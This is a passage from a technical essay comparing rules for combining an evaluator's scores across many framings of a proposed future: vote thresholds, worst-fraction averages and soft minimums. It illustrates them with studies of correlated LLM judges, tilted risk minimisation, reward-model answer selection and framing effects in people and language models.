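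With p = 0.95, q = 0.6 and 20 framings, the error rates are:

| Approvals required | Acceptable futures wrongly rejected | Unacceptable futures wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (simple majority) | Almost none | 76% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| 17 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 20 (unanimity) | 64% | 0.004% |

Requiring 16 approvals instead of 20 nearly eliminates false rejections, but it approves about one in every 20 unacceptable futures. Whether that is an improvement depends on λ. A simple majority is a poor rule whenever false approvals matter at all, because an unacceptable future passes under 12 of its 20 framings on average.

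The formula gives every framing one vote, which is right only if all framings are equally informative. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, consider voters who differ in how often they are right. If the voters are independent and both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand, each vote should be weighted in proportion to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is now that voter's chance of being right. A voter who is right 95 percent of the time then counts about seven times as much as one who is right 60 percent of the time.

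These formulas all require estimates of p and q, which can be much worse than one would hope. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on high-school students' faulty Python programs. The models typically passed more than 96 percent of valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of invalid feedback, which puts q above 0.75. About 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. If both errors are equally bad, λ is about 0.08, and the formula with p = 0.96 and q = 0.75 requires 12 approvals out of 14.

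Jain and colleagues found a threshold close to this one by experiment. Their best rule rejected feedback whenever at least four models objected, which means requiring 11 approvals if every model answers. This only roughly supports the formula, because they minimised the error in the estimated share of valid feedback, not the loss from wrong verdicts. They also needed feedback that people had already labelled. Someone approving futures will rarely have many past futures whose right verdicts they know, so p and q will often be guesses.

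Their rule passed 95.5 percent of the valid feedback and caught 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2 percent under a simple majority. Independent models with rates of exactly 96 and 25 percent would have passed 99.8 percent and caught 48 percent. Some of this gap may come from models with worse rates than those, and some probably comes from models making the same mistakes.

### When framings fail together

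Framings are unlikely to be independent either. If two framings both leave out the drowned villages, both will probably get a yes, so the second yes adds very little. The best measurements of this problem come from panels of language models acting as judges.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, formed ten judges by giving each of five models two styles of prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula for the *effective number* of independent judges is

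n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. It gives about 3.5 for these ten judges, and can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 5, however many similar judges join the panel. (The figure describes how much their average error varies. Hossain and colleagues warn that 3.5 judges could not simply replace the ten.) On their main dataset, judges with different prompt styles were as correlated as judges with the same style. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

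Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models from seven families. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent. Asking the same model again adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 when they put the same question to one model repeatedly.

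*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that the four AI safety judges it tested are roughly independent. For every pair of judges, fewer than 20 percent of the cases in which either one flipped its verdict were flipped by both. But whether that overlap indicates independence depends on how often the judges flip. Two independent judges would overlap by 20 percent if each flipped a third of cases, but by only about 5 percent if each flipped a tenth.

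None of these studies varied the description of a future while keeping the evaluator fixed, so the correlation between framings could be higher or lower. A correlation of 0.2 can still serve as an example. Yang and colleagues model correlated votes by letting the pass rate vary from case to case, following a beta distribution whose spread depends on the correlation, ρ. Their model predicted the accuracy of their panels to within two percentage points, while a model that assumed independence was typically off by eight or nine.

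With the same p, q and 20 framings as before, the model gives much higher error rates. Requiring 16 approvals now wrongly rejects 7 percent of acceptable futures and wrongly approves 28 percent of unacceptable ones. If λ = 1, the best threshold only increases from 17 to 18, but each error rate rises from 1.6 percent to about 14 percent.

Unanimity changes differently. Its false rejections fall from 64 to 32 percent because objections now cluster on fewer futures. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, prove that for jurors who are all equally able and equally correlated, there is a quota at which correlation does not affect the chance of a correct verdict. Positive correlation makes a correct verdict less likely below that quota and more likely above it. For an acceptable future, 20 out of 20 is above the quota. For an unacceptable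 future, the correct verdict needs only one objection, and correlation makes it more likely that there won't be any, so false approvals rise from 0.004 to 3.3 percent.

Twenty approvals out of 20 are much weaker evidence than they appear. If the framings are independent, the result is about 9,800 times as likely for an acceptable future as for an unacceptable one. With a correlation of 0.2, it is only 21 times as likely. That isn't enough to justify approval at λ = 1,000, which under this model would take more than 350 unanimous framings, compared with 16 if they were independent. Looking for framings that fail for different reasons would probably be more productive than adding more of the same kind.

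A single correlation figure can also miss the most dangerous pattern, in which errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges. Hossain and colleagues found that in this case the measured correlation can fall even as majority verdicts become less reliable. If eight of ten framings leave out the drowned villages, and approval requires 80 percent of framings, the two that mention the villages can't block the plan, whatever the average correlation is.

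### What the outvoted framings can hide

With a required share of 80 percent, the rule gives the right verdict on three of the four invented futures:

| Future | Approvals | Third-lowest score | Required-share rule (80%) | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 80 | Approve | Approve |
| B | 1 of 10 | 46 | Reject | Reject |
| C | 7 of 10 | 10 | Reject | Reject |
| D | 9 of 10 | 80 | Approve | Reject |

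These verdicts hold for any required share above 70 percent and up to 90 percent. At 70 percent, C also passes, and above 90 percent the rule requires unanimity and rejects A. Between those limits, the rule gives the right verdict on A despite its one damning framing and on B despite its one flattering framing. It gives the wrong verdict on D, where the minority framing is the accurate one.

The rule counts votes, so its result also doesn't depend on how bad the outvoted scores are. Robey and colleagues note that their method can likewise disregard very large losses if they occur under a small enough fraction of changes. For this reason, Rostek advises against quantile maximisation when the spread of outcomes matters.

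This rule can pass a future with a much lower mean score than one it fails. A future that scores 51 under eight framings and 0 under two passes with a mean of 40.8, while one that scores 100 under seven framings and 49 under three fails with a mean of 84.7. Someone who trusts only whether each framing approves, and not the scores, may accept this, but anyone who thinks that 0 means a disaster and 49 a near miss should not.

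A partial remedy is to use the share only as a first test. Rostek notes that financial firms typically use value-at-risk, a quantile of losses, to rule out some options before choosing the remaining option with the best average. An evaluator could likewise require both approval under 80 percent of framings and a mean of at least 50. This would reject the future with eight scores of 51 and two of 0, as well as B and C. But D would still pass, as would a future with eight scores of 80 and two of 0, which has a mean of 64.

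## Giving low scores more weight: the worst-fraction average and the soft minimum

The required-share rule ignores how low the outvoted scores are. The worst-fraction average and the soft minimum both take this into account, and at suitable settings a single low score doesn't decide the verdict under either method.

### Averaging only the lowest scores

The worst-fraction average is the average score of the lowest-scoring framings that together make up a chosen fraction α of the total weight. With ten equally weighted framings and α at 30 percent, only the three lowest scores count. For future A these are 5, 80 and 80, which average 55, so A passes. At 20 percent they are 5 and 80, which average 42.5, so A fails. If the fraction ends partway through a framing, only that part of the framing counts. At 25 percent, half of the third framing counts, so A's average is (5 + 80 + 40)/2.5, or exactly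 50.

When α is 100 percent, the worst-fraction average is the mean. As α shrinks, the higher scores drop out, and once α is no larger than the weight of the lowest-scoring framing, only the lowest score remains. With ten equally weighted framings, averaging "the worst 5 percent" is therefore the same as requiring unanimity. A small fraction gives a different result from unanimity only if there are many framings.

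The rule comes from finance, as an alternative to value-at-risk, which is a quantile and so ignores how bad the cases beyond it are. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, argue for averaging the losses beyond that point instead, and give a method that finds the quantile and the average together. Translated into scores, with wᵢ for the weight of framing i, the worst-fraction average is the largest value that

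c − (1/α) Σ wᵢ max(c − sᵢ, 0)

can take for any number c. For A at 30 percent, the best c is 80. Only the score of 5 falls short of it, by 75 points, so the result is 80 − (0.1 × 75)/0.3 = 55. The formula is unnecessary for ten scores, but an investor who has to search through a huge number of portfolios can often reduce the problem to linear programming, which computers handle well.

A looser definition, "the average of all scores at or below the quantile", gives wrong results on short lists with ties. A's second-lowest score is 80, and all ten of its scores are at or below 80, so this definition would average them all and give 72.5 for the "worst 20 percent". *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the measure to such cases, which matter in practice because many models use a finite list of scenarios.

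They also point out that the measure is *coherent*, meaning it meets a standard list of requirements for risk measures. For scores, this implies that averaging two evaluators' scores can't give a worse result than the average of their separate results. Quantiles don't always have this property. Suppose two evaluators each give a future 0 under two of ten framings and 80 under the other eight, with their zeros on different framings. The third-lowest score is 80 for each of them, so each approves at a required share of 80 percent. If we average their scores first, four framings get 40, and the future fails. The average of the worst 30 percent is 26.7 for each evaluator and 40 for the averaged scores, so the future fails whether or not we average first.

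The main drawback of the rule is that scores outside the worst fraction don't count. A future that scores 100 under seven framings and 49 under three has a worst-30-percent average of 49 and fails by one point.

### The soft minimum

The soft minimum uses every score, but gives low ones more influence. With sharpness β, it is

M = −(1/β) ln(Σ wᵢ exp(−βsᵢ)).

The soft minimum converts each score into a number that is large for low scores and small for high ones, averages those numbers, and converts the average back into a score. At β = 0.02, a score of 80 becomes 0.202 and a score of 5 becomes 0.905. For A, the average is 0.9 × 0.202 + 0.1 × 0.905 = 0.272, which converts back to a score of 65.1.

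When β is close to zero, exp(−βs) is almost the straight line 1 − βs, so M is close to the mean. When β is large, the lowest score dominates the sum. M is at least the lowest score and exceeds it by at most ln(1/w)/β, where w is the weight of the lowest-scoring framing. With ten equal weights, this limit is 46 points at β = 0.05 and 2.3 points at β = 1, where A's soft minimum is 7.3.

For small β, the soft minimum is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance of the scores. This approximation can be misleading because unusually high scores also increase the variance, so raising a score can lower the result. The soft minimum itself never falls when a score rises. If all ten of B's framings scored 46, the soft minimum and the approximation would both be 46. Raising one score to 100, as in B, increases the soft minimum at β = 0.05 to 48.0 but lowers the approximation to 44.8.

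Economists use the same formula for a person with constant absolute risk aversion, which suggests a way to choose β. The person choosing it considers a future that scores 0 under half its framings and 100 under the rest, and decides what uniform score would be equally acceptable. An answer of 50 corresponds to the mean, about 28 to β = 0.02, and about 14 to β = 0.05.

High scores still raise the soft minimum, so the future with seven scores of 100 and three of 49 passes with 69.7 even at β = 0.05. This can be a weakness, because high scores can also offset very low ones. The future with eight scores of 80 and two of 0 just passes at β = 0.02, with a soft minimum of 50.9. At β = 0.05 its soft minimum is 30.8, and its worst-30-percent average is 26.7.

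### What an opponent could do by changing the weights

The two rules are more alike than their formulas suggest. Both can be understood by imagining an opponent who wants the future to fail, and who can't change any scores but can move weight between framings before we take the average.

For the worst-fraction average, the opponent can't give any framing more than 1/α times its original weight. With ten equally weighted framings and α at 30 percent, this cap is one third, so the opponent puts a third of the weight on each of the three lowest scores. At 100 percent, the cap equals the original weights, so the opponent can't change them. At 10 percent, the opponent can put all the weight on the lowest score.

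For the soft minimum, there is no cap, but the opponent pays a charge for departing from the original weights. The charge depends on the *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another. If the new weights are qᵢ, it is

D(q‖w) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/wᵢ),

which is zero if the weights are unchanged and positive otherwise. The soft minimum is the lowest total the opponent can reach when the charge is added to the average:

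M = the minimum over q of [Σ qᵢsᵢ + (1/β) D(q‖w)].

To see why, let q* be the weights proportional to wᵢ exp(−βsᵢ). Substituting these into the formulas shows that the expression in brackets equals M + (1/β) D(q‖q*) for any q. Relative entropy is never negative, so the opponent does best by choosing q*, and the total is then M. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) gives the equivalent result for losses, where the opponent tries to raise the average.

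For future A at β = 0.02, the opponent raises the weight of the damning framing from 10 to 33 percent, which lowers the average to 55.1. The charge adds back 10.0, for a total of 65.1. The opponent in the worst-30-percent rule gives that framing almost the same weight and gets an average of 55, so the charge accounts for almost all of the ten-point gap between the two results. At β = 0.05, the same departure from the original weights adds a smaller charge, and the opponent raises the damning framing's weight to 83 percent. In B at the same β, the opponent lowers the weight of the one flattering framing from 10 percent to 0.7 percent.

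This justifies both rules more clearly than calling them "a compromise between the mean and the minimum". Equal weights are a guess about how much each framing deserves to count, and the rules protect against errors in that guess. Anyone who thinks no framing could deserve more than three times its assigned weight has a reason to set α to one third.

The protection can be considerable. In the example based on Demski's objection, where one framing gives 0 and all the others 100, the low framing needed more than half the weight to block approval under the mean rule. Under the worst-30-percent rule it needs more than 15 percent. Under the soft minimum it needs about 27 percent at β = 0.02 and 7.6 percent at β = 0.05. (Anyone who plants a damning framing gets the same extra influence.)

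### How the verdict depends on the setting

| Future | Right verdict | Worst 20% | Worst 30% | Soft minimum, β = 0.02 | Soft minimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | 42.5 | 55 | 65.1 | 47.2 |
| B | Reject | 46 | 46 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| C | Reject | 10 | 10 | 49.2 | 33.0 |
| D | Reject | 42.5 | 55 | 65.1 | 47.2 |

At a bar of 50, the worst-30-percent rule and the soft minimum at β = 0.02 approve A and D and reject B and C, as the required-share rule does. At the other two settings, everything fails. As before, D always gets the same result as A.

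The worst-fraction average gives the right verdict on A, B and C for any α from 25 to about 64 percent. The soft minimum does so for β between about 0.019 and 0.045. At β = 0.02, barely inside this range, B and C miss the bar by less than a point. At β = 0.01, all four futures pass.

With the soft minimum, the effect of a given β also depends on the units of the scores. Suppose someone marks the same futures out of 10 instead of 100, with a bar of 5, and keeps β at 0.05. A now gets 7.1, B gets 5.1 and C gets 5.9, and all four futures pass, although all four failed when the scores were out of 100. To keep the verdicts the same, β has to become 0.5. The worst-fraction average gives the same verdicts on either scale, because dividing the scores and the bar by 10 just divides the result by 10. Neither rule depends on where the scale puts zero, which was the problem with multiplying scores together.

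A larger example shows how changing the settings reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a future is scored under 20 framings, and each score is either 80 or 5. Each rule then requires a minimum number of 80s. As in the earlier example, each framing independently gives an 80 with probability 0.95 if the future is acceptable and 0.6 if it is unacceptable. The last column shows how many 80s each rule would require if the low scores were 40 instead of 5.

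| Rule | 80s needed if the rest are 5s | Acceptable futures wrongly rejected | Unacceptable futures wrongly approved | 80s needed if the rest are 40s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12 | Almost none | 60% | 5 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.02 | 16 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 7 |
| Worst 30% | 18 | 7.5% | 0.4% | 16 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.05 | 19 | 26% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Unanimity | 20 | 64% | 0.004% | 20 |

The soft minimum at β = 0.05 is stricter than the worst-30-percent rule when the low scores are 5s and much more lenient when they are 40s. The worst-fraction average depends mostly on how many framings go badly, while the soft minimum at this setting depends more on how badly they go. As with the required-share rule, the error rates would be higher if the framings tended to fail together.

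### Tilted losses in machine learning

Someone training a machine-learning model faces a similar choice. The usual method is to minimise the average *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model is on each training example. This can produce a model that does well on typical examples and terribly on rare ones. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, replace the average with

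(1/t) ln((1/N) Σ exp(t × lossᵢ)),

where N is the number of examples and t is a parameter they call the tilt. If we treat a loss as a negative score, this is the soft minimum with its sign reversed, and t takes the place of β. The formula itself was much older. Researchers had used versions of it since the 1970s to approximate a maximum smoothly. For a family of simple models, Li and colleagues prove that as t rises above zero, the trained model's largest loss never increases and its average loss never decreases. Any gain in the worst case thus tends to cost something on average.

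They also connect the tilt to quantiles, and a simple version of the argument works for framings. Every framing that scores c or lower contributes at least its weight times exp(−βc) to the sum inside the soft minimum, and the whole sum equals exp(−βM). The share of framings, by weight, that score c or lower is therefore at most exp(−β(M − c)). If a future just passes with M = 50 at β = 0.05, at most about 8 percent of its framings by weight scored 0. The guarantee is much weaker for scores near the bar, and M would have to be about 82 to ensure on its own that 80 percent of framings by weight reach 50.

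The 2020 paper describes this as a link to "superquantile" methods. The term is confusing here because superquantile is usually another name for CVaR, while the paper approximates an ordinary quantile, the kth smallest loss. The longer 2023 version treats the two separately and introduces a tilted version of value-at-risk, which Li and colleagues show can approximate the true quantile better than CVaR does in some cases.

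Some of the most impressive results in the 2020 paper come from *negative* tilts, which, unlike the soft minimum, reduce the influence of the worst examples. In one test, the experimenters trained models to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing 40 percent of the training answers with random numbers. On clean test data, ordinary training had an error of 2.83, the best existing method 1.51 and the tilted method 1.10. A model trained only on the clean examples had an error of 1.07. The experimenters knew that the worst examples were mostly noise, but someone who sees one low score among ten usually doesn't know whether it is noise.

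Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, adapt the method to data that arrive one example at a time. With a single example, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the ordinary loss, whatever the tilt. They therefore drop the logarithm, so that each example changes the model in proportion to exp(t × loss). (Someone who scores framings one at a time doesn't need this fix, because they can keep a running total of the exponentials and take the logarithm at the end.)

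Their two small simulations show why the sign of the tilt matters. In both, 10 percent of the points were outliers. When the aim was to fit a line to the other 90 percent, a tilt of −0.5 recovered the line well, while a tilt of +0.5 pulled it towards the outliers. When the aim was to detect the outliers, a tilt of +0.2 found more of them but also raised more false alarms, and a tilt of −0.2 missed about half. Yıldırım and colleagues leave choosing the tilt automatically to future work.

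The 2020 paper also allows two different tilts at once, one within groups of examples and another between groups. This could suit framings well. Framings that only reword the same facts could form a group, and the evaluator's scores within it could be averaged, since disagreement there suggests a fault in the evaluator. A soft minimum across groups would then give extra weight to any set of facts that made the future look bad. Li and colleagues use two tilts for data with both noisy examples and rare classes, so the method's value for descriptions is untested.

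### Agents with two objectives

*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) tests functions of this kind on simulated agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent has a performance objective, such as delivering bottles quickly, and an alignment objective, such as not leaving any on the floor. The functions combine the agent's estimates of how well an action serves each objective.

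Smith and colleagues transform each estimate x with a function that penalises losses more than it rewards gains, then add the results. One of their functions, 1 − exp(−x), ranks actions exactly as a soft minimum with β = 1 would, but it gives almost no credit for gains above 1, and they leave it out of their main table of results. The function that did best, which they call SFELLA, is related to the soft minimum but not equivalent to it. It keeps the exponential for losses but uses ln(x + 1) for gains, so it still gives some credit for large gains.

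Smith and colleagues compared it with a plain sum and with an existing method that raises the alignment objective to a threshold before optimizing performance. They trained the agents over 5,000 attempts in each of four small grid worlds and repeated each experiment 100 times. The scores below combine both objectives and are averaged over the whole learning period.

| Environment | What the agent should avoid | SFELLA | Threshold method | Plain sum |
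|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | Dropping bottles, which break | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| UnbreakableBottles | Leaving dropped bottles behind | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | Leaving doors open | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | Pushing a box into a corner for good | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

SFELLA won clearly in BreakableBottles and narrowly in Doors. It lost badly in Sokoban and narrowly to the plain sum in UnbreakableBottles, where the agent can pick a dropped bottle up again. After learning, the best of the new functions performed almost the same as the threshold method, so the advantage was mainly in making fewer mistakes during learning. This helps an agent that learns in the real world, but it has no obvious counterpart when an evaluator judges a fixed future.

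The results also depended heavily on the scale of the rewards, often as much as on the choice of function. Multiplying the alignment rewards by 10 raised SFELLA's Sokoban score from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly above the threshold method. In BreakableBottles, multiplying them by 100 lowered SFELLA's score from 6.54 to −3.49, while the plain sum got 6.05.

### Choosing answers when scorers disagree

A more recent use of the soft minimum is closer to the problem of approval. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose among several answers that a language model has written to the same prompt. It picks the answer with the highest soft minimum instead of the usual choice, the answer with the highest average score. A variant, DARC-ε, considers all the answers whose soft minimum is close to the best and picks the one whose scores vary least.

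In the main test with human raters, Zou and colleagues split the raters into two groups, using one group's scores to choose the answers and the other's to evaluate them. The last column in the table is a worst-fraction average, which shows the raters' average satisfaction on the worst 10 percent of prompts.

| Prompts | Method | Average rating | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Worst 10% of prompts |
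|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Highest average | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All | DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| All | DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| Most disputed fifth | Highest average | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Most disputed fifth | DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| Most disputed fifth | DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The rise in the *average* rating is more surprising than the better results on the worst prompts. If the selection scores had shown each answer's true average, no method could have achieved a higher average rating than picking the highest-scoring answer. A likely explanation is that an average over a limited number of raters is partly luck, especially when the raters disagree. Zou and colleagues similarly note that a disputed answer needs many more ratings before anyone can be confident of its average. A cautious estimate takes the observed average and subtracts a multiple of the standard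 deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings.

The penalty for uncertainty and the soft minimum reflect different reasons for caution. The penalty disappears as ratings accumulate, while the soft minimum keeps penalising low scores however many ratings there are. Someone who has sampled ten framings out of thousands may want both.

DARC-ε helped mainly on prompts where raters disagreed. On the least disputed fifth of prompts, it raised the average rating by 0.125 and mostly tied with the usual method. On the most disputed fifth, it raised the average rating by 1.037, with 51 wins, 45 ties and 4 losses.

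Collecting several human ratings is expensive, so Zou and colleagues also tried using a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings). They reworded each answer several times while preserving its style, and had the model score every version. This resembles scoring a future under several rewordings, except that the thing being judged is itself text. The reward tended to vary more across rewordings on prompts where people disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The method identified 64 of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, compared with 20 expected by chance.

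On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a standard set of chatbot prompts, DARC lowered the standard deviation across rewordings from 6.50 to 5.41, while the average reward fell from 4.53 to 4.46. This is weaker evidence than the human ratings, because sensitivity to rewording is close to what the method is designed to reduce. Zou and colleagues also warn that mild rewordings can fail to reveal a reward model's biases. If the model favours apologetic answers and every rewording keeps the apology, the scores will be consistent but wrong.

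In a further test they used three reward models, taking a soft minimum over rewordings for each model and then another across the models. They first rescaled the scores for every prompt, because the models score on different scales. DARC did better than picking the highest average on 278 of 500 prompts, tied on 173 and did worse on 49.

### The average and the tail in tests of harm

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, use both rules in one evaluation, at different stages. They put 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models, and three language models acting as judges scored each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. (Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models under test.)

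High scores are bad here, so they combined the three judges' scores with a soft *maximum*. Their setting is equivalent to β = 5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 100. If one judge gives a response 1 and the other two give it 0, the result is 0.78, while the mean is 0.33. They then combined the four kinds of harm into one risk figure per response, which has no upper limit in practice, and averaged the worst 5 percent of responses for each model. This is a worst-fraction average over about 45 prompts.

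Their clearest example of why the tail matters compares two models with almost the same average risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 versus 0.463) but a higher risk on the worst 5 percent of prompts (3.78 versus 3.50). Abhishek and colleagues propose admitting only models whose tail risk is below a chosen limit. A limit of 3.6 would admit Gemini and exclude Claude.

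The difference is uncertain, however, because the 95 percent intervals for the two tail figures, 3.30 to 4.25 and 3.15 to 3.83, overlap considerably. The paper's own example of a decision that flips is even less convincing. It compares gpt-oss-120b with DeepSeek-Chat, but these rank seventh and eighth by both measures, and the interval for the difference between their tail figures includes zero.

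Ranking the 11 models by the tail instead of the average only swaps Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper's abstract reports more than twofold differences in the tail between models with similar averages, but its main results don't show this. Among models whose averages are within 10 percent of each other, the largest difference in the tail is about 13 percent. Changing the sharpness of the soft maximum by about a quarter in either direction didn't change the ranking, but it moved the risk figures slightly, which can be enough to change the verdict on a model close to the limit.

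## How much verdicts change with the description, and what each rule would then reject

The choice of rule matters only if the same future often gets different verdicts under different descriptions. Researchers have measured how often this happens in people and in language models, though mostly for rewordings. Some studies report enough detail to work out what verdicts each rule would have produced.

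### The disease problem

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the sure programme. A second group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the sure programme.

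The effect is usually smaller than this. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers, with nearly 30,000 participants, found that the effect was small to moderate on average and differed greatly between experimental designs.

Each participant saw only one wording, so the results don't show who would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, a gap of 50 points means that at least half of them would have. If exactly half would, then 22 percent of people choose the sure programme under both wordings, 28 percent choose the gamble under both, and 50 percent switch. For those who switch, unanimity approves neither programme, and nor does an 80 percent share, which amounts to unanimity when there are only two framings. The mean rule, with a yes counting as 100 and a no as 0, gives each programme a score of 50 and approves both, so none of these rules helps someone who has to pick one.

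### Learning from people who don't switch

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how much one can learn from data like these, where each person answers only once. Its example is a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1 percent did. Afterward, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9 percent took part.

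Suppose a default only ever pulls people towards itself. Everyone who signed up under the old arrangement would then have stayed in under the new one, so 49.1 percent of employees join either way. Likewise, the 14.1 percent who opted out under the new arrangement would not have signed up under the old one. Together these groups are the 63.2 percent whose choice doesn't depend on the default, and 49.1/63.2, or 77.7 percent, of them want to be in the plan. In general, if a share *a* of people say yes under the less favourable framing and a share *b* under the more favourable one, the proportion of consistent people who prefer yes is

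a / (a + 1 − b).

The method also assumes that employees hired before and after the change were alike, that the default didn't alter what they wanted, and that people who choose the same thing under both arrangements really prefer it. The last assumption fails for anyone who makes the same mistake under both, for example by always giving too little weight to retirement.

The calculation doesn't show what the other 36.8 percent want, so on these assumptions alone, anywhere from 49.1 to 85.9 percent of all employees could prefer to be in the plan. Goldin and Reck found that groups with more consistent employees were keener on the plan, so it would be unwise to assume the switchers are like everyone else. If switchers resemble consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, 75 percent of all employees prefer the plan. A different model, in which people stay with the default when little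 is at stake for them, gives 69.2 percent.

These estimates let us measure both kinds of error on real choices. A default, like a description, changes what people choose without changing the options, so we can treat the two defaults as two framings of the plan. Unanimity then approves the plan for only the 49.1 percent who join either way, and wrongly rejects it for 29 to 35 percent of the employees who want it. Under the mean rule, a switcher's average of 50 reaches the bar, so the plan passes for 85.9 percent, including 44 to 54 percent of the employees who don't want it. Because the method assumes that consistent employees are right, it finds no wrongful approvals under unanimity and no wrongful rejections under the mean rule.

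Goldin and Reck's approach also suggests that a panel judging the same future could go by the evaluators whose answers don't change with the description, instead of combining each evaluator's answers. In the disease problem, 44 percent of these consistent evaluators would prefer the sure programme and 56 percent the gamble. The drawback is that this rule would also count people whose answers are consistent because of a fixed prejudice.

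### A reversal may cost nothing

In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) object that experiments like the disease problem don't show how much anyone loses by switching. The expected loss from a poor choice is the probability of making it multiplied by how much worse it is than the best option. Every programme in the disease problem saves 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors loses nothing by switching.

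This matters for unanimity and the required-share rule because they count votes. Suppose the bar is 50, the value of the fallback. Wrongly rejecting a future that deserves a 51 then loses one point, while wrongly rejecting one that deserves a 90 loses 40. If most reversals happen to futures close to the bar, unanimity could reject many acceptable futures and lose little. If they happen to futures like A, the loss is large. A count of reversals doesn't distinguish these cases, so one needs the scores as well.

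Some evidence suggests that reversals cluster in close cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had language models judge 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The verdicts that changed with the wording mostly concerned morally ambiguous disputes. How consistently a model answered when asked the same thing again predicted whether a new wording would change its verdict, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model.

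The objection is weaker for the pension plan. The firm added 50 cents to every dollar an employee saved, on savings of up to 6 percent of salary. Employees had to stay two years to qualify for these contributions. Those who stayed that long and wanted to save, but never got round to signing up, could miss contributions worth up to 3 percent of salary.

### One voting rule, described in two ways

The largest reversal in a recent study of language models comes from *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). Wang and Zhang asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which everyone alive chooses A or B. People who choose A survive whatever happens, and people who choose B survive only if enough others choose it. One version stated that A is safe and that B is deadly if less than half choose it. The other stated that a majority for A would kill those who chose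 B, and that a majority for B would save everyone. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of answers to the first version and 68.8 percent of answers to the second.

Wang and Zhang call the versions logically equivalent, and they do imply the same outcome for every voter, except in an exact tie, which the second version leaves open. But each version leaves a different part of the rule implicit. The first doesn't state that a majority for B saves everyone, and the second doesn't state that A is safe. A careful reader could work out the missing part, so this case is somewhere between a rewording and a selection.

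All 11 model families moved towards B, but by very different amounts. Mistral's three models went from choosing B in 0 percent of answers to 100 percent, and DeepSeek's three went from 25 to 35 percent. If we treat the percentage of answers choosing each option as its approval score, unanimity approves A for only two families, DeepSeek and Gemini, and B for none. It approves neither option for the other nine. The mean rule approves A for eight families and B for Mistral, whose average for B is exactly 50 percent. It approves neither for Claude and Kimi, partly because their models often declined to choose.

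### Gains and losses in language models

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested more ordinary rewordings. Its four scenarios are modeled on the disease problem and involve an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the safe option saves a third of what is at risk, and the gamble saves all or none of it. Each model made 120 choices under gain wording and 120 under loss wording. In some runs, the model could first read up to four of seven cards with more facts about the options.

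The table shows how often each model chose the safe option. For the verdicts, these percentages serve as approval scores for that option, with a threshold of 50.

| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Unanimity | Mean rule | Loss wording, four cards | Unanimity, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | Reject | Approve | 96% | Approve |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | Approve | Approve | 94% | Approve |
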